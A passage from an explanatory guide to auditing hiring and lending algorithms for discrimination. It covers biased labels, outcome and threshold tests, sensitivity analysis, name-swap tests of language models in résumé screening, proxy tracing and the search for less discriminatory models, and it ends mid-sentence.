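Even with correct labels, these tests cannot distinguish between some very different causes, as Hardt and colleagues proved with two lending scenarios. In one, the score combines an applicant's financial record with something that reveals their group, such as the languages they speak at home. In the other, the score is the applicant's income, which determines whether they repay and happens to differ between groups. Many people would object to the language-based score but accept the income-based one. Yet the tests give the same results for both, because Hardt and colleagues made each combination of group, score and repayment equally common in the two scenarios. They advise choosing reliable labels and warn against treating a pass as proof of fairness or a failure as proof of unfairness.

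The choice of test therefore depends on an assumption about the people behind the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as ability, from what they can observe, such as an exam result. They describe two assumptions that connect the two:

- "What you see is what you get" means that the observations reflect the real quality closely. An error-rate test needs this to be true of the labels.
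- "We're all equal" means that the groups barely differ in the real quality, so a gap in the observations comes from how someone measured it. This assumption justifies comparing selection rates.

"We're all equal" is true if the invented firm's managers were biased, and the impact ratio of 0.6 then correctly indicates discrimination. If the managers were accurate, "what you see is what you get" is true, and the perfect error rates are the better guide. Friedler and colleagues add that an organisation may adopt "we're all equal" as a policy even if the groups differ, because it thinks people should not lose out for things beyond their control, such as the quality of their local school. In a later version of the argument, *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, they point out that using training data unchanged also involves a value judgment, because it implies that reproducing the data would be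 just.

### What an error-rate test can still catch

Few real models copy the record perfectly, and an error-rate test can detect unfairness that a model adds to it. In an earlier example, the firm trained a model on a skills test and an address, and it advanced 160 of the 200 qualified As but 40 of the 200 qualified Bs. Among the people the managers marked suitable, the model selected 80% of As and 20% of Bs (24 of 120). The rates are the same among all qualified people, so the auditor finds the full 60-point gap despite the 80 wrong labels.

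The test works here because the managers ignored addresses. The qualified Bs they wrongly marked down were as likely to live north of the river as the qualified Bs they marked correctly, so the model selected the same share of both. If the model had learned the managers' prejudice, it would have rejected mainly the people they had wrongly marked down, and those people are missing from the calculation. An error-rate test is therefore least reliable when a model most closely imitates biased decisions.

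Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, tested six fairness measures, including equal opportunity, on data they had biased themselves. They had scores estimating how likely each of about 130,000 US citizens was to sign up for a state agency's services. They treated these scores as the truth and created an unbiased label by using a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. To create label bias, they raised the threshold to 0.7 for Black people and lowered it to 0.3 for White people.

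When the true base rates were equal, all six measures showed more bias in the data with wrong labels than in the unbiased data. In the original data, where 12% of Black people and 54% of White people scored above 0.5, most of the measures barely changed when the labels were wrong. All six showed substantial bias even when the labels were right. An auditor with a single real dataset would have no unbiased version to compare it with, so could not tell how much of a gap came from the labels.

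### When wrong labels create a false alarm

Biased labels can also make a fair model look unfair. Suppose the invented firm replaced its copying model with one that selects exactly the 200 qualified people in each group. Judged against the managers' marks, the new model would select 80 of the 380 "unsuitable" Bs. Its false positive rate would be 21% for group B and zero for group A, and its precision would be 60% for group B and 100% for group A. An auditor who trusted the marks would conclude that the model favoured group B, and might recommend going back to the old one.

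Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, found a false alarm of this kind in real data. They recorded 112 students from urban and rural India speaking English, their second language, and ran the recordings through speech-recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They counted the software's mistakes by comparing its output with transcripts by freelancers like those Indian AI firms hire. The software appeared to make many more mistakes with rural speakers.

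The researchers then checked the transcripts against the recordings in two rounds, and the gap between urban and rural speakers disappeared. The transcribers, who were urban, had corrected rural students' grammar despite instructions not to, so the audit had counted the software as wrong when it wrote down what the students actually said. The sample was small, but it shows that wrong labels alone can produce an apparent gap. Mishra and Gorana could check the transcripts by listening to the recordings again, but an employer has no comparable record of an applicant's ability.

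### Comparing how well accepted people do

The economist Gary Becker proposed a different check, the outcome test, which compares the success of accepted applicants across groups. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its White borrowers, this suggests the bank accepted only exceptionally safe minority applicants. The test needs no outcomes for rejected applicants. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular ways of detecting discrimination.

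Its weakness is that it relies on averages, while discrimination happens at the cutoff. Suppose a lender knows exactly how likely each applicant is to repay:

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 0 |
| 86% | 0 | 100 |
| 82% | 100 | 100 |

If the lender accepts everybody with at least an 80% chance of repaying, 88.5% of accepted As and 84% of accepted Bs repay. By the outcome test, the lender would appear too easy on group B, although it held everyone to the same standard. Now suppose it requires 85% from Bs but keeps the 80% threshold for As. It turns away 100 Bs who are just as likely to repay as 100 As it accepts. The repayment rate for Bs rises to 86%, which is still below that of As, so the lender still appears to favour group B even though it is discriminating against them.

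Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the average includes people far from the margin between acceptance and rejection. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that comparing acceptance rates as well may not solve it. In their example, police search 71% of drivers in one group and 64% in another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. If police search drivers in the first group who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband, the figures fit equally well with a threshold of 35% or 25% for the second group. The police would be discriminating against the first group if the second group's threshold is 35%, and against the second group if it is 25%.

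Simoiu and colleagues developed a "threshold test" that estimates each group's range of risk together with the cutoff applied to that group. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test could mislead in practice. To give a single answer, the threshold test must assume that racial differences in risk follow a common pattern across police departments. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) says the test also takes considerable statistical knowledge to use. A more direct approach is to compare only people who were barely accepted, as the study of the retail chain's promotions tried to do, but there are often too few of them for a precise result.

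The outcome test would also miss the discrimination at the invented firm. Everyone its managers marked "suitable" was qualified, so the success rate is 100% in both groups. If managers later underrate the Bs they hire, those Bs will seem less successful than they are, which again looks like favouritism towards group B.

### Evidence from outside the record

To find out whether the firm's managers were biased or accurate, an auditor needs information that did not come from the managers. One option is blind re-rating, in which new assessors judge a sample of old applications without knowing the applicants' groups. Only the 380 Bs marked "unsuitable" are in question. If the managers were biased, 80 of them (21%) were qualified, and a random sample of 20 would include at least one qualified person more than 99% of the time, whereas if the managers were accurate, it would include none.

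Real assessors make mistakes, so the auditor should also have them re-rate As marked "unsuitable". If they wrongly approve 10% of unqualified people, they would approve 10 of 100 such As. They would approve about 29 of 100 such Bs if the managers were biased, and 10 if the managers were accurate. This comparison assumes that the assessors judge both groups equally well, that the files contain enough information to judge ability, and that nothing else in the files reveals the group. New raters can easily bring their own biases, as Mishra and Gorana's transcribers show. Bakalar and colleagues checked Facebook's human labellers with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that estimates how strict each rater is with each group, but this also requires correct answers for some of the cases.

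The auditor can also compare the recorded outcomes with a second measure of the same quality. At the invented firm, this could be the skills test that every qualified person passes. If the managers were biased, 200 Bs would pass, and if they were accurate, 120 would. The hospital study of patients' costs and illnesses exposed a biased label this way. The auditor has to assume that the second measure is closer to the truth and does not share the bias of the first. A bonus that depends on the manager's rating, for example, would agree with the rating even if the rating was unfair.

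The firm could also hire a random sample of the people its managers rejected and see how they perform. The sample would represent everyone who was turned away, but the new employees' performance might still be measured unfairly. If the same managers rate them and again mark down 40% of the good Bs, the experiment will understate how many good applicants the firm had been missing. The auditor must also assume that the new hires receive the same training and support as everyone else.

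### How many wrong labels would change the result

An auditor who can't collect new evidence can still calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a finding. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova worked out how to do it for error-rate tests in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). In the simplest version, one group's labels are all correct, and the errors in the other group's labels all go in the same direction, as at the invented firm.

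Let m be the number of Bs marked "suitable" and s the number of those whom the model selects. Let u be the number of Bs whom the model selects although the managers marked them "unsuitable", and h the unknown number of qualified Bs whom the managers missed. The true positive rate for group B then lies between

$$\frac{s}{m+h} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+\min(h,u)}{m+h}$$

The lower figure applies if the model rejected everyone the managers missed, and the upper figure if it selected as many of them as possible. The table shows the results for the copying model and for the imperfect model from the start of this section, which had a true positive rate of 80% in both groups when judged against the record.

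| Qualified Bs the managers missed | As a share of qualified Bs | Copying model, rate for B | Imperfect model, rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 8% | 92% | 74–82% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% | 69–83% |
| 40 | 25% | 75% | 60–75% |
| 80 | 40% | 60% | 48–60% |
| *Rate for A, for comparison* | | *100%* | *80%* |

If the managers missed even one qualified B, the copying model's true rates are unequal. The imperfect model might still find equal shares of qualified As and Bs if the managers missed up to 30 qualified Bs. If they missed more than 30, it must find a smaller share of qualified Bs than of qualified As, whichever Bs they missed.

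Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to Compas, whose labels record arrests rather than crimes. In FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are less likely to catch White offenders, the data understate how many White defendants reoffended. Fogliato and colleagues considered a scenario in which an extra 12% of White defendants reoffended without being caught, which would make the true rates of reoffending equal for Black and White defendants. In most versions of this scenario, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than the measured gaps. It is therefore not safe to assume that the gaps are due to unequal rates of reoffending.

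The finding that Compas was calibrated was fragile. Compas would have failed a standard test of calibration if there had been just 20 uncaught White reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers required the uncaught reoffenders to be spread more evenly across the scores, the number rose to 30.

Sensitivity analysis can also weaken a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a model that appeared, on sentencing data from Pennsylvania, to overestimate the risk that White offenders would reoffend. If 6.9% of White reoffenders and no Black reoffenders had escaped arrest, the model could have been calibrated for actual reoffending. Changing it to match the arrest records would then have made its predictions of actual crime less fair.

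An auditor cannot use the calculation to find out how many labels are wrong, and without further assumptions its ranges can be too wide to be useful. For Compas, the AUC among White defendants was 0.69 based on recorded outcomes, but if 12% of them had reoffended without being caught, it could have been anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. A small amount of outside evidence narrows the range considerably. If accurate assessors re-rated a random 100 of the invented firm's 380 "unsuitable" Bs and found 5 who were qualified, the best estimate would be 19 qualified Bs missed by the managers, close to the table's row for 20. The auditor could also check how many of those 5 the model had selected, which would show whether the true rate was nearer the top or the bottom of that row's range.

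## Testing a tool with paired applications

In a paired test, the auditor submits applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the results. If the results differ consistently, the tool must be responding to that sign, because nothing else has changed. Social scientists call this a correspondence experiment and have long used it to test human employers. Unlike comparisons of selection rates and error rates, a paired test doesn't depend on who happened to apply. The auditor also doesn't need to know real applicants' groups or, as error rates require, trust their labels.

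### How to run the test

1. Choose realistic applications, either real ones without their personal details or invented ones. Include some borderline cases, because a tool that rejects every version of an application leaves nothing to compare.
2. Make copies of each application that differ only in the sign of group membership.
3. Check that the tool recognises the sign, for example by asking a language model to state the applicant's race and sex.
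4. Submit every version under the same instructions, and submit some of them twice to see how much the answers vary on their own.
5. Compare the versions of each application and work out whether chance could explain the gap.

Suppose the invented firm tries out a language model, and an auditor submits each of 1,000 résumés to the model twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B.

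| | B version advances | B version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A version advances | 300 | 40 |
| A version rejected | 20 | 640 |

The model advances 340 A versions and 320 B versions, a gap of 2 percentage points. In 940 pairs, both versions got the same answer, so only the other 60 show which name the model favours. McNemar's test compares the 40 pairs that favoured A (b) with the 20 that favoured B (c):

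$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{19^2}{60} \approx 6.0$$

Values above 3.84 are significant by the same 1-in-20 standard used for selection rates, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If 1,000 real As and 1,000 real Bs had produced the same two rates, the usual test for selection rates would give a z of only 0.95. The paired test is more sensitive because both versions of each application have the same qualifications.

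The gap alone does not show whether the model marks Bs down or As up. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore includes a control résumé with no name. Some models scored named résumés below the control, and others scored them above it. In some cases this happened for both men's and women's names, so having any name can change a score.

### Tests of human employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), about 6.5% of the résumés with Black-sounding names led to a callback, and the rate for White-sounding names was about 3.2 points higher, or 50% more callbacks. Recruiters might notice two identical résumés, so researchers testing employers can assign names at random to varied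 applications and compare the average results for each group of names.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. J-PAL, a research centre that summarised the study, gives a penalty of 0.6 points for applicants over 40. The gap between men and women was not significant overall, but some firms favoured women and others favoured men.

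The racial gap also varied widely between firms. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong for only about one in 20 of the companies it flags. An average across employers can therefore be a poor guide to any one employer, and the same is true of AI models.

### Early tests of language models

The first large tests of language models, published in 2024, gave conflicting results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can measure how similar two documents are. They added names to 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions and selected the 10% most similar to each description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests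 and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found the opposite pattern. They took the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than White ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the developers' efforts to correct bias may have caused this.

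*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers assigned names and qualifications at random rather than using matched pairs, so the groups were equally qualified on average. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

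If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to advance than White men, and Black men 1.4 percentage points less likely. An auditor who compared Black and White applicants without separating men from women would have found a gap of only 0.07 points in the scores, because the effects for men and women partly cancel out. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that when the researchers extended the experiment to five models, all five favoured women and most scored Black men below White men.

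### Tests of newer models

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model decided whether to call back the applicants in 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, but ten of the 12 later models tested for this favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

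Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023. The averages also don't show how often a name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out, so the gap was only 3 points.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black names 0.2 points less often than White names, a difference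 that could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that any gaps in these models were small under the conditions tested. But the researchers used only 12 basic applications in each field, and in lending and triage the ranking test could have missed a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research.

The newest study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), tests older models on a different decision, salary. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate each applicant's salary, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once in the role of a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions also described men and women in different words, so this was not a simple name swap.

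### Why the results conflict

Four of these studies tested GPT-3.5 and came to different conclusions about it:

| Study | What GPT-3.5 had to provide | Result by sex | Result by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured non-White applicants |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Favoured Black women over White women, but White men over Black men |
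| Gao and colleagues | Callback decision | Favoured men | Favoured White applicants |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Favoured men | Less consistent across the five models |

OpenAI released more than one version of GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the disagreement. The studies also differed in the task they used, the amount of information given to the model and the way each applicant's group was signalled.

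#### Scoring or ranking

The format of the question may matter. In the charitable-aid benchmark *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. However, the candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking. This was about twice the largest effect of a candidate's group, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always lists the A version first could therefore mistake an effect of position for bias.

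Ranking identical applications causes another problem. The models ranked four candidates equal every time when they differed only in their names, but also when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence that the models were careful about race. Asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets of candidates with different qualifications, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality. The models described these requests as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

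Rankings can also change when scores look stable. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) illustrated this with 100 basic candidates and variants signalling traits such as age and disability. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the study's limits, but some results for rank movement and ranking quality were borderline. One of these came from the neutral version, so an auditor should not assume that every change in rank is due to a candidate's group.

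#### How much the model knows about the job

Karvonen and Marks found almost no gap when they used short prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. After they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they gave only yes-or-no answers. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the company's statements about diversity made little difference.

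Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their results do not rule out similar effects in the 2026 models. An employer needs to test the exact instructions it plans to use, including the job description and any company information.

#### Which names the auditor chooses

Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, reflecting the relative sizes of the two groups in the US population. When they used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. This reversed their main finding by race, although the models and résumés were the same.

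Using names that are equally common across racial groups helps auditors separate the effect of race from that of a name's familiarity. Using names in realistic proportions better shows what applicants would experience, because a tool that marks down rare names will harm a group whose names are rarer, whatever the reason for the penalty.

Using only a few names can also confuse the effect of a group with the effect of those particular names. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 full names, while *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which examines résumé summaries, used 320 first names. Even a large set does not isolate race completely, because names also give clues about education, income and citizenship.

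A name can have less effect when the résumé contains more information. When Wilson and Caliskan reduced each résumé to a name and job title, the share of tests with a significant difference between men and women rose from 63% to 85.2%. An auditor who submits unusually short applications may therefore overestimate the gap that applicants with full résumés would face.

### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the invented firm's model ignores names but advances everyone who lives north of the river, as 80% of As and 20% of Bs do. The auditor starts with a set of résumés in which half the addresses are in the north, and tries three kinds of swap:

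| What differs between the two versions | A versions that advance | B versions that advance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Name, plus an address drawn from where each group actually lives | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Name, plus a northern address for every A and a southern one for every B | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The model shows no gap when only the name is swapped, but among real applicants it advances As four times as often as Bs. Swapping the address as well reveals a gap, though its size depends on how the auditor assigns the addresses. The middle row matches the gap among real applicants, and the bottom row shows the largest effect the address could have.

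Gaebler and colleagues found a similar limitation with real applications. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex had little effect on the differences in selection rates between groups, and a second model could still predict both quite accurately from what remained. They conclude that passing a name-swap test offers only limited assurance.

A name swap would also miss the effect of college affiliations that Karvonen and Marks found. They removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges.

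A passing result also applies only to the groups the auditor tested. Keita and colleagues cite an analysis of experiments on human employers that found discrimination against disabled and older applicants to be at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. They also cite research in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it. A test that only swaps names typical of different races would miss discrimination based on disability or age.

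### Deciding what belongs to the group

Swapping more details catches more proxies, but the auditor must then decide which details indicate group membership and which are qualifications. Keita and colleagues changed more than names and pronouns. The female version of one résumé described an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version described a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Such wording may reflect how people tend to describe men and women, but an employer could reasonably want a technical lead for some jobs.

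The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). A paired test seems to treat race as a detail that a researcher can change while keeping everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category, made up partly of the meanings and relationships society attaches to it. On this view, a researcher cannot remove everything associated with being Black and still have race left to test. Deciding whether a difference in treatment is discriminatory then requires a moral judgment about what the category involves and what makes the treatment wrong, which an experiment cannot supply.

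One reply is that the experiment doesn't need to change anyone's race. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011) that researchers can study the effect of how a decision-maker perceives a person. An auditor can easily change the name on an application, and if the tool then changes its answer, the employer has to explain why under any theory of race. This is a good defence of the name swap, but it limits what the result means. The auditor has measured the tool's response to particular names, including whatever they suggest about class or nationality, but not the total effect of belonging to a group.

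The reply is less helpful for colleges, addresses and job descriptions, which can provide relevant information as well as reveal a group. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also indicates prestige and academic focus. They found that suppressing the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the preference for the Black colleges, which suggests that prestige was not the main cause. An auditor needs access to a model's internals to make that check.

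Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, has the auditor first divide features into "merit" and signs of a protected group. The method then resets the listed signs to the advantaged group's values and checks whether the decision changes. In the Adult income data, Barach counted education, working hours and type of employment as merit. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but did not equalise selection rates, because the merit features also correlated with protected groups. The method also misses any proxy that the auditor leaves off the list.

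Auditors who cannot agree on such a list can report the effect of each kind of change separately. Keita and colleagues did this with 300 of their résumés and four models. When only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of the models gave the male version a significantly higher salary estimate when acting as a regular recruiter, and one did when acting as a senior recruiter. When only the descriptive wording differed, the male wording raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. Readers can then count both effects, or disregard the effect of the wording if they consider "technical lead" a qualification rather than a sign of sex.

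## Tracing proxies inside a model and searching for a fairer one

A paired test can reveal only the proxies the auditor thought to swap. An auditor with access to the model and its data can search for other proxies directly and build alternative models to find out whether the firm could have avoided the gap.

### Components that reveal the group and change the decision

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues treat a model as a program made up of smaller calculations, such as a single question in a decision tree. They look for a calculation whose result both reveals a person's group and affects the model's decision. A postcode rule that picks out an even mix of White and Black neighbourhoods affects the decision but reveals nothing about race, so it doesn't count as a proxy.

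They measure the association between a component's result X and the group Z as

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X\mid Z) + H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(Z | X) is the remaining uncertainty about the group once X is known. The result is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For the invented firm's address variable, it is 0.16.

Influence is the chance that the decision changes if the auditor replaces one person's result for that component with the result of another person chosen at random. Suppose the firm advances everyone who passes its skills test and lives north of the river. A random swap changes which side of the river a person is listed as living on half the time, but this changes the decision only for the 40% who pass the test, so the influence of address is 20%.

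This method can find discrimination that doesn't show up in selection rates. In one of Datta and colleagues' examples, a lender favours White neighbourhoods but also approves people elsewhere who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. Approval rates can then be equal even though the model still sorts people by race.

Datta and colleagues removed sex from the Adult income data and trained a decision tree on the rest. The tree's first question was about relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Their repair software kept that question but replaced a later one about education with a fixed answer, which greatly reduced the influence of relationship status. In a set of Japanese credit records, the suspicious component was joblessness, which a lender might reasonably consider. The software cannot judge whether using it is reasonable, so the researchers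 leave that decision to a person.

The auditor needs the model's code, data on people's groups and a developer who isn't trying to hide anything. The software examines one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that together have a large effect. It works on linear models, decision trees and similar methods, but not on the neural networks behind language models.

### Testing a feature against the legitimate target

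Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, propose a rule for deciding which features are acceptable. Their input accountability test asks whether a feature still predicts the group once the auditor has accounted for the quality the firm legitimately wants:

$$\text{feature} = \alpha \times \text{target} + \varepsilon$$

The auditor fits this equation to past records and checks whether ε, the part of the feature that the target doesn't explain, differs between groups. If it does, the firm should drop the feature.

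The test is based on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 US Supreme Court case about minimum heights and weights for prison guards. The prison said it needed strong guards. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but found that the prison had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job required.

Bartlett and colleagues simulated a similar prison with 800 guards and 1,200 applicants. A height cutoff of 5 feet 10 inches rejected 93% of the women and 61% of the men. The simulated women were weaker on average, so this gap alone did not show that the cutoff was unfair. But among the guards, women were about 35 percentage points less likely than men to clear the cutoff after accounting for strength, so height failed the test. A measure of muscle mass passed, with a difference of about 1 percentage point that could easily be due to chance.

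The test can miss a proxy if the target is biased. Suppose the invented firm adds an interview grade from the same managers, who pass exactly the people they mark "suitable". The grade fails the test when the target is true qualification, because the managers passed all the qualified As but only 60% of the qualified Bs. But it passes when the target is the managers' own marks, because those marks explain the grade completely. Even with that target, the test would still catch the address, which the managers ignored.

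Bartlett and colleagues suggest checking a doubtful target by treating it as a feature and testing it against another measure of the same quality. In their simulation, managers' biased performance scores failed when tested against muscle mass.

Very large datasets can cause false alarms. With 2 million simulated guards, muscle mass showed a statistically significant difference of 0.13 percentage points, although the simulation contained no bias. An auditor should therefore consider the size of a difference as well as its significance.

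In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis uses simulated mortgage pricing to argue that checking inputs cannot prevent discrimination, because correlations are too common and machine-learning models too flexible. In their main examples, Bartlett and colleagues test one feature at a time with simple equations, and they largely leave combinations of features to future work.

### Splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts

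An auditor can also estimate how much of a gap comes from differences in people's recorded characteristics. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to do this for rates in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder developed regression versions in 1973. For promotions, the calculation is

$$r_A-r_B = \underbrace{\sum_k (s_{A,k}-s_{B,k})\,r_{A,k}}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{\sum_k s_{B,k}\,(r_{A,k}-r_{B,k})}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

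where s is the share of a group in category k, and r is a promotion rate, either for the whole group or for its members in that category.

Suppose 60% of As and 40% of Bs at the invented firm hold a professional licence. The firm promotes 50% of As with a licence and 20% of those without, compared with 30% and 10% of Bs. Overall, it promotes 38% of As and 18% of Bs. If it promoted Bs at the same rates as As with the same licence status, 32% of Bs would be promoted. Licences therefore explain 6 points of the 20-point gap, and 14 remain unexplained. If the auditor uses the Bs' promotion rates as the baseline instead, licences explain 4 points and 16 remain unexplained.

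The unexplained part includes the effect of anything relevant that the records leave out, so it does not prove discrimination. The explained part can still reflect discrimination if the factors used to explain the gap are themselves biased. Suppose managers give a high rating to 40% of group A and 24% of group B, although the groups are equally able, and the firm promotes half of those with high ratings and a tenth of the rest. It then promotes 26% of group A and 19.6% of group B. Controlling for the rating explains the entire 6.4-point gap. If the auditor could control for true ability instead, that would explain none of the gap.

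The same problem could arise with real promotion records. At the retail chain where managers appear to have underestimated women's "potential", an auditor who controlled for potential scores would have dismissed about half of the promotion gap between men and women.

### When attribution scores mislead

Feature-attribution software estimates how much each feature contributed to a person's score. A common method uses Shapley values from game theory. It adds the features to the model's input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score that each feature causes.

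Correlated features make the results ambiguous. Suppose the invented firm's model uses only the address, and everyone north of the river attended one school while everyone south of it attended another. A northern applicant scores 36.8%, which is 4.8 points above the average. One version of the method fills in hidden features at random and attributes all 4.8 points to the address. This requires scoring people who don't exist, such as northerners who attended the southern school. Another version uses the known features to infer the hidden ones. Because the school reveals the address, this version attributes 2.4 points to the address and 2.4 to the school, although the model never uses the school.

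A model can also spread its weight over ten features that always occur together, so that each gets a small attribution. An auditor who looks only for large attributions would miss the features' combined effect. Treating closely related features as a group helps, but the auditor still has to decide which features belong in it.

### Similar accuracy, different gaps

An auditor who finds a proxy still does not know whether the firm had a less discriminatory alternative, and the existence of one can decide a disparate-impact case in the United States. Emily Black and other researchers point out that several models can be equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals and groups, a phenomenon they call model multiplicity.

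Suppose the invented firm compares the imperfect model from the section on error rates with an alternative, judging both against the managers' marks:

| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| As selected | 200 of 500 (40%) | 170 of 500 (34%) |
| Bs selected | 120 of 500 (24%) | 158 of 500 (31.6%) |
| Group B's impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Mistakes about As | 80 | 70 |
| Mistakes about Bs | 48 | 58 |
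| All mistakes | 128 | 128 |

Whether the alternative qualifies depends on the standard. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group, and this one fails because it makes more recorded mistakes about Bs. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts in employment cases have required an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC has suggested the looser "comparably effective".

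### How far a search can go

A firm might argue that a fairer model would have to be less accurate. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this is true. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the cost the firm puts on false positives. If group A has the higher base rate, an alternative with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the original model's utility is no higher than

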